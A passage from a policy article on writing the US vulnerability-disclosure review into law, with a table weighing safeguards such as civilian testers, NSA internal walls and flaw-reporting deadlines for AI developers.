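In May 2017, days after the WannaCry attack, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act, short for Protecting our Ability to Counter Hacking. It would have written the vulnerability review into law, with a permanent board chaired by Homeland Security and yearly reports to Congress. Congress never passed the bill, and the White House published its own charter for the review that November.

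A law would stop a president from quietly abolishing the board or rewriting its rules in a classified memo. But the PATCH Act left the board to write its own policy on which flaws to disclose, so it would have guaranteed a review process more than any particular outcome. A law could also lock in a process that Healey and Daniel already want to change, because Congress is slow to amend its laws.

A new bill could leave the meetings to officials and close particular gaps in the charter. It could require agencies to submit any flaw that has no patch, even if the maker already knows about it, and bar them from treating a contract for access to a model as a "partner agreement". According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from this year, calls for independent audits and security testing of frontier AI systems, but not of the agency that reviews them.

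### Who could act, and who could check

Most of these safeguards don't need Congress, but a later president could undo any that rest on an executive order.

| Safeguard | What it would take | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres as assessors | A Defense Department contract, or an executive order to make their use compulsory | That they took part, but not whether their grades were right |
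| Criteria for trusted partners | An executive order, or a decision by the agencies to publish them | The criteria, and any refusals that companies make public |
| Civilian testers in the lead | An executive order, plus a statute to protect their independence | Who makes the decision, and any reports the testers may publish |
| A wall inside the NSA | An order from the NSA's director | Almost nothing |
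| A deadline for reporting flaws | A contract with the developer | Reports that makers receive, and dates if the NSA publishes hashes |
| Reports and audits | An executive order, or a statute to make them permanent | The published totals, but not the flaws behind them |
| A legal basis for the VEP | A statute | The rules, and whether the required reports appear |

The reporting deadline would help clinics with a Linden the most, and developers could ask for it before their next review. A single company might hesitate to annoy a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have a better chance if they all asked for the same clause, as they did when they sent joint comments on the August framework.
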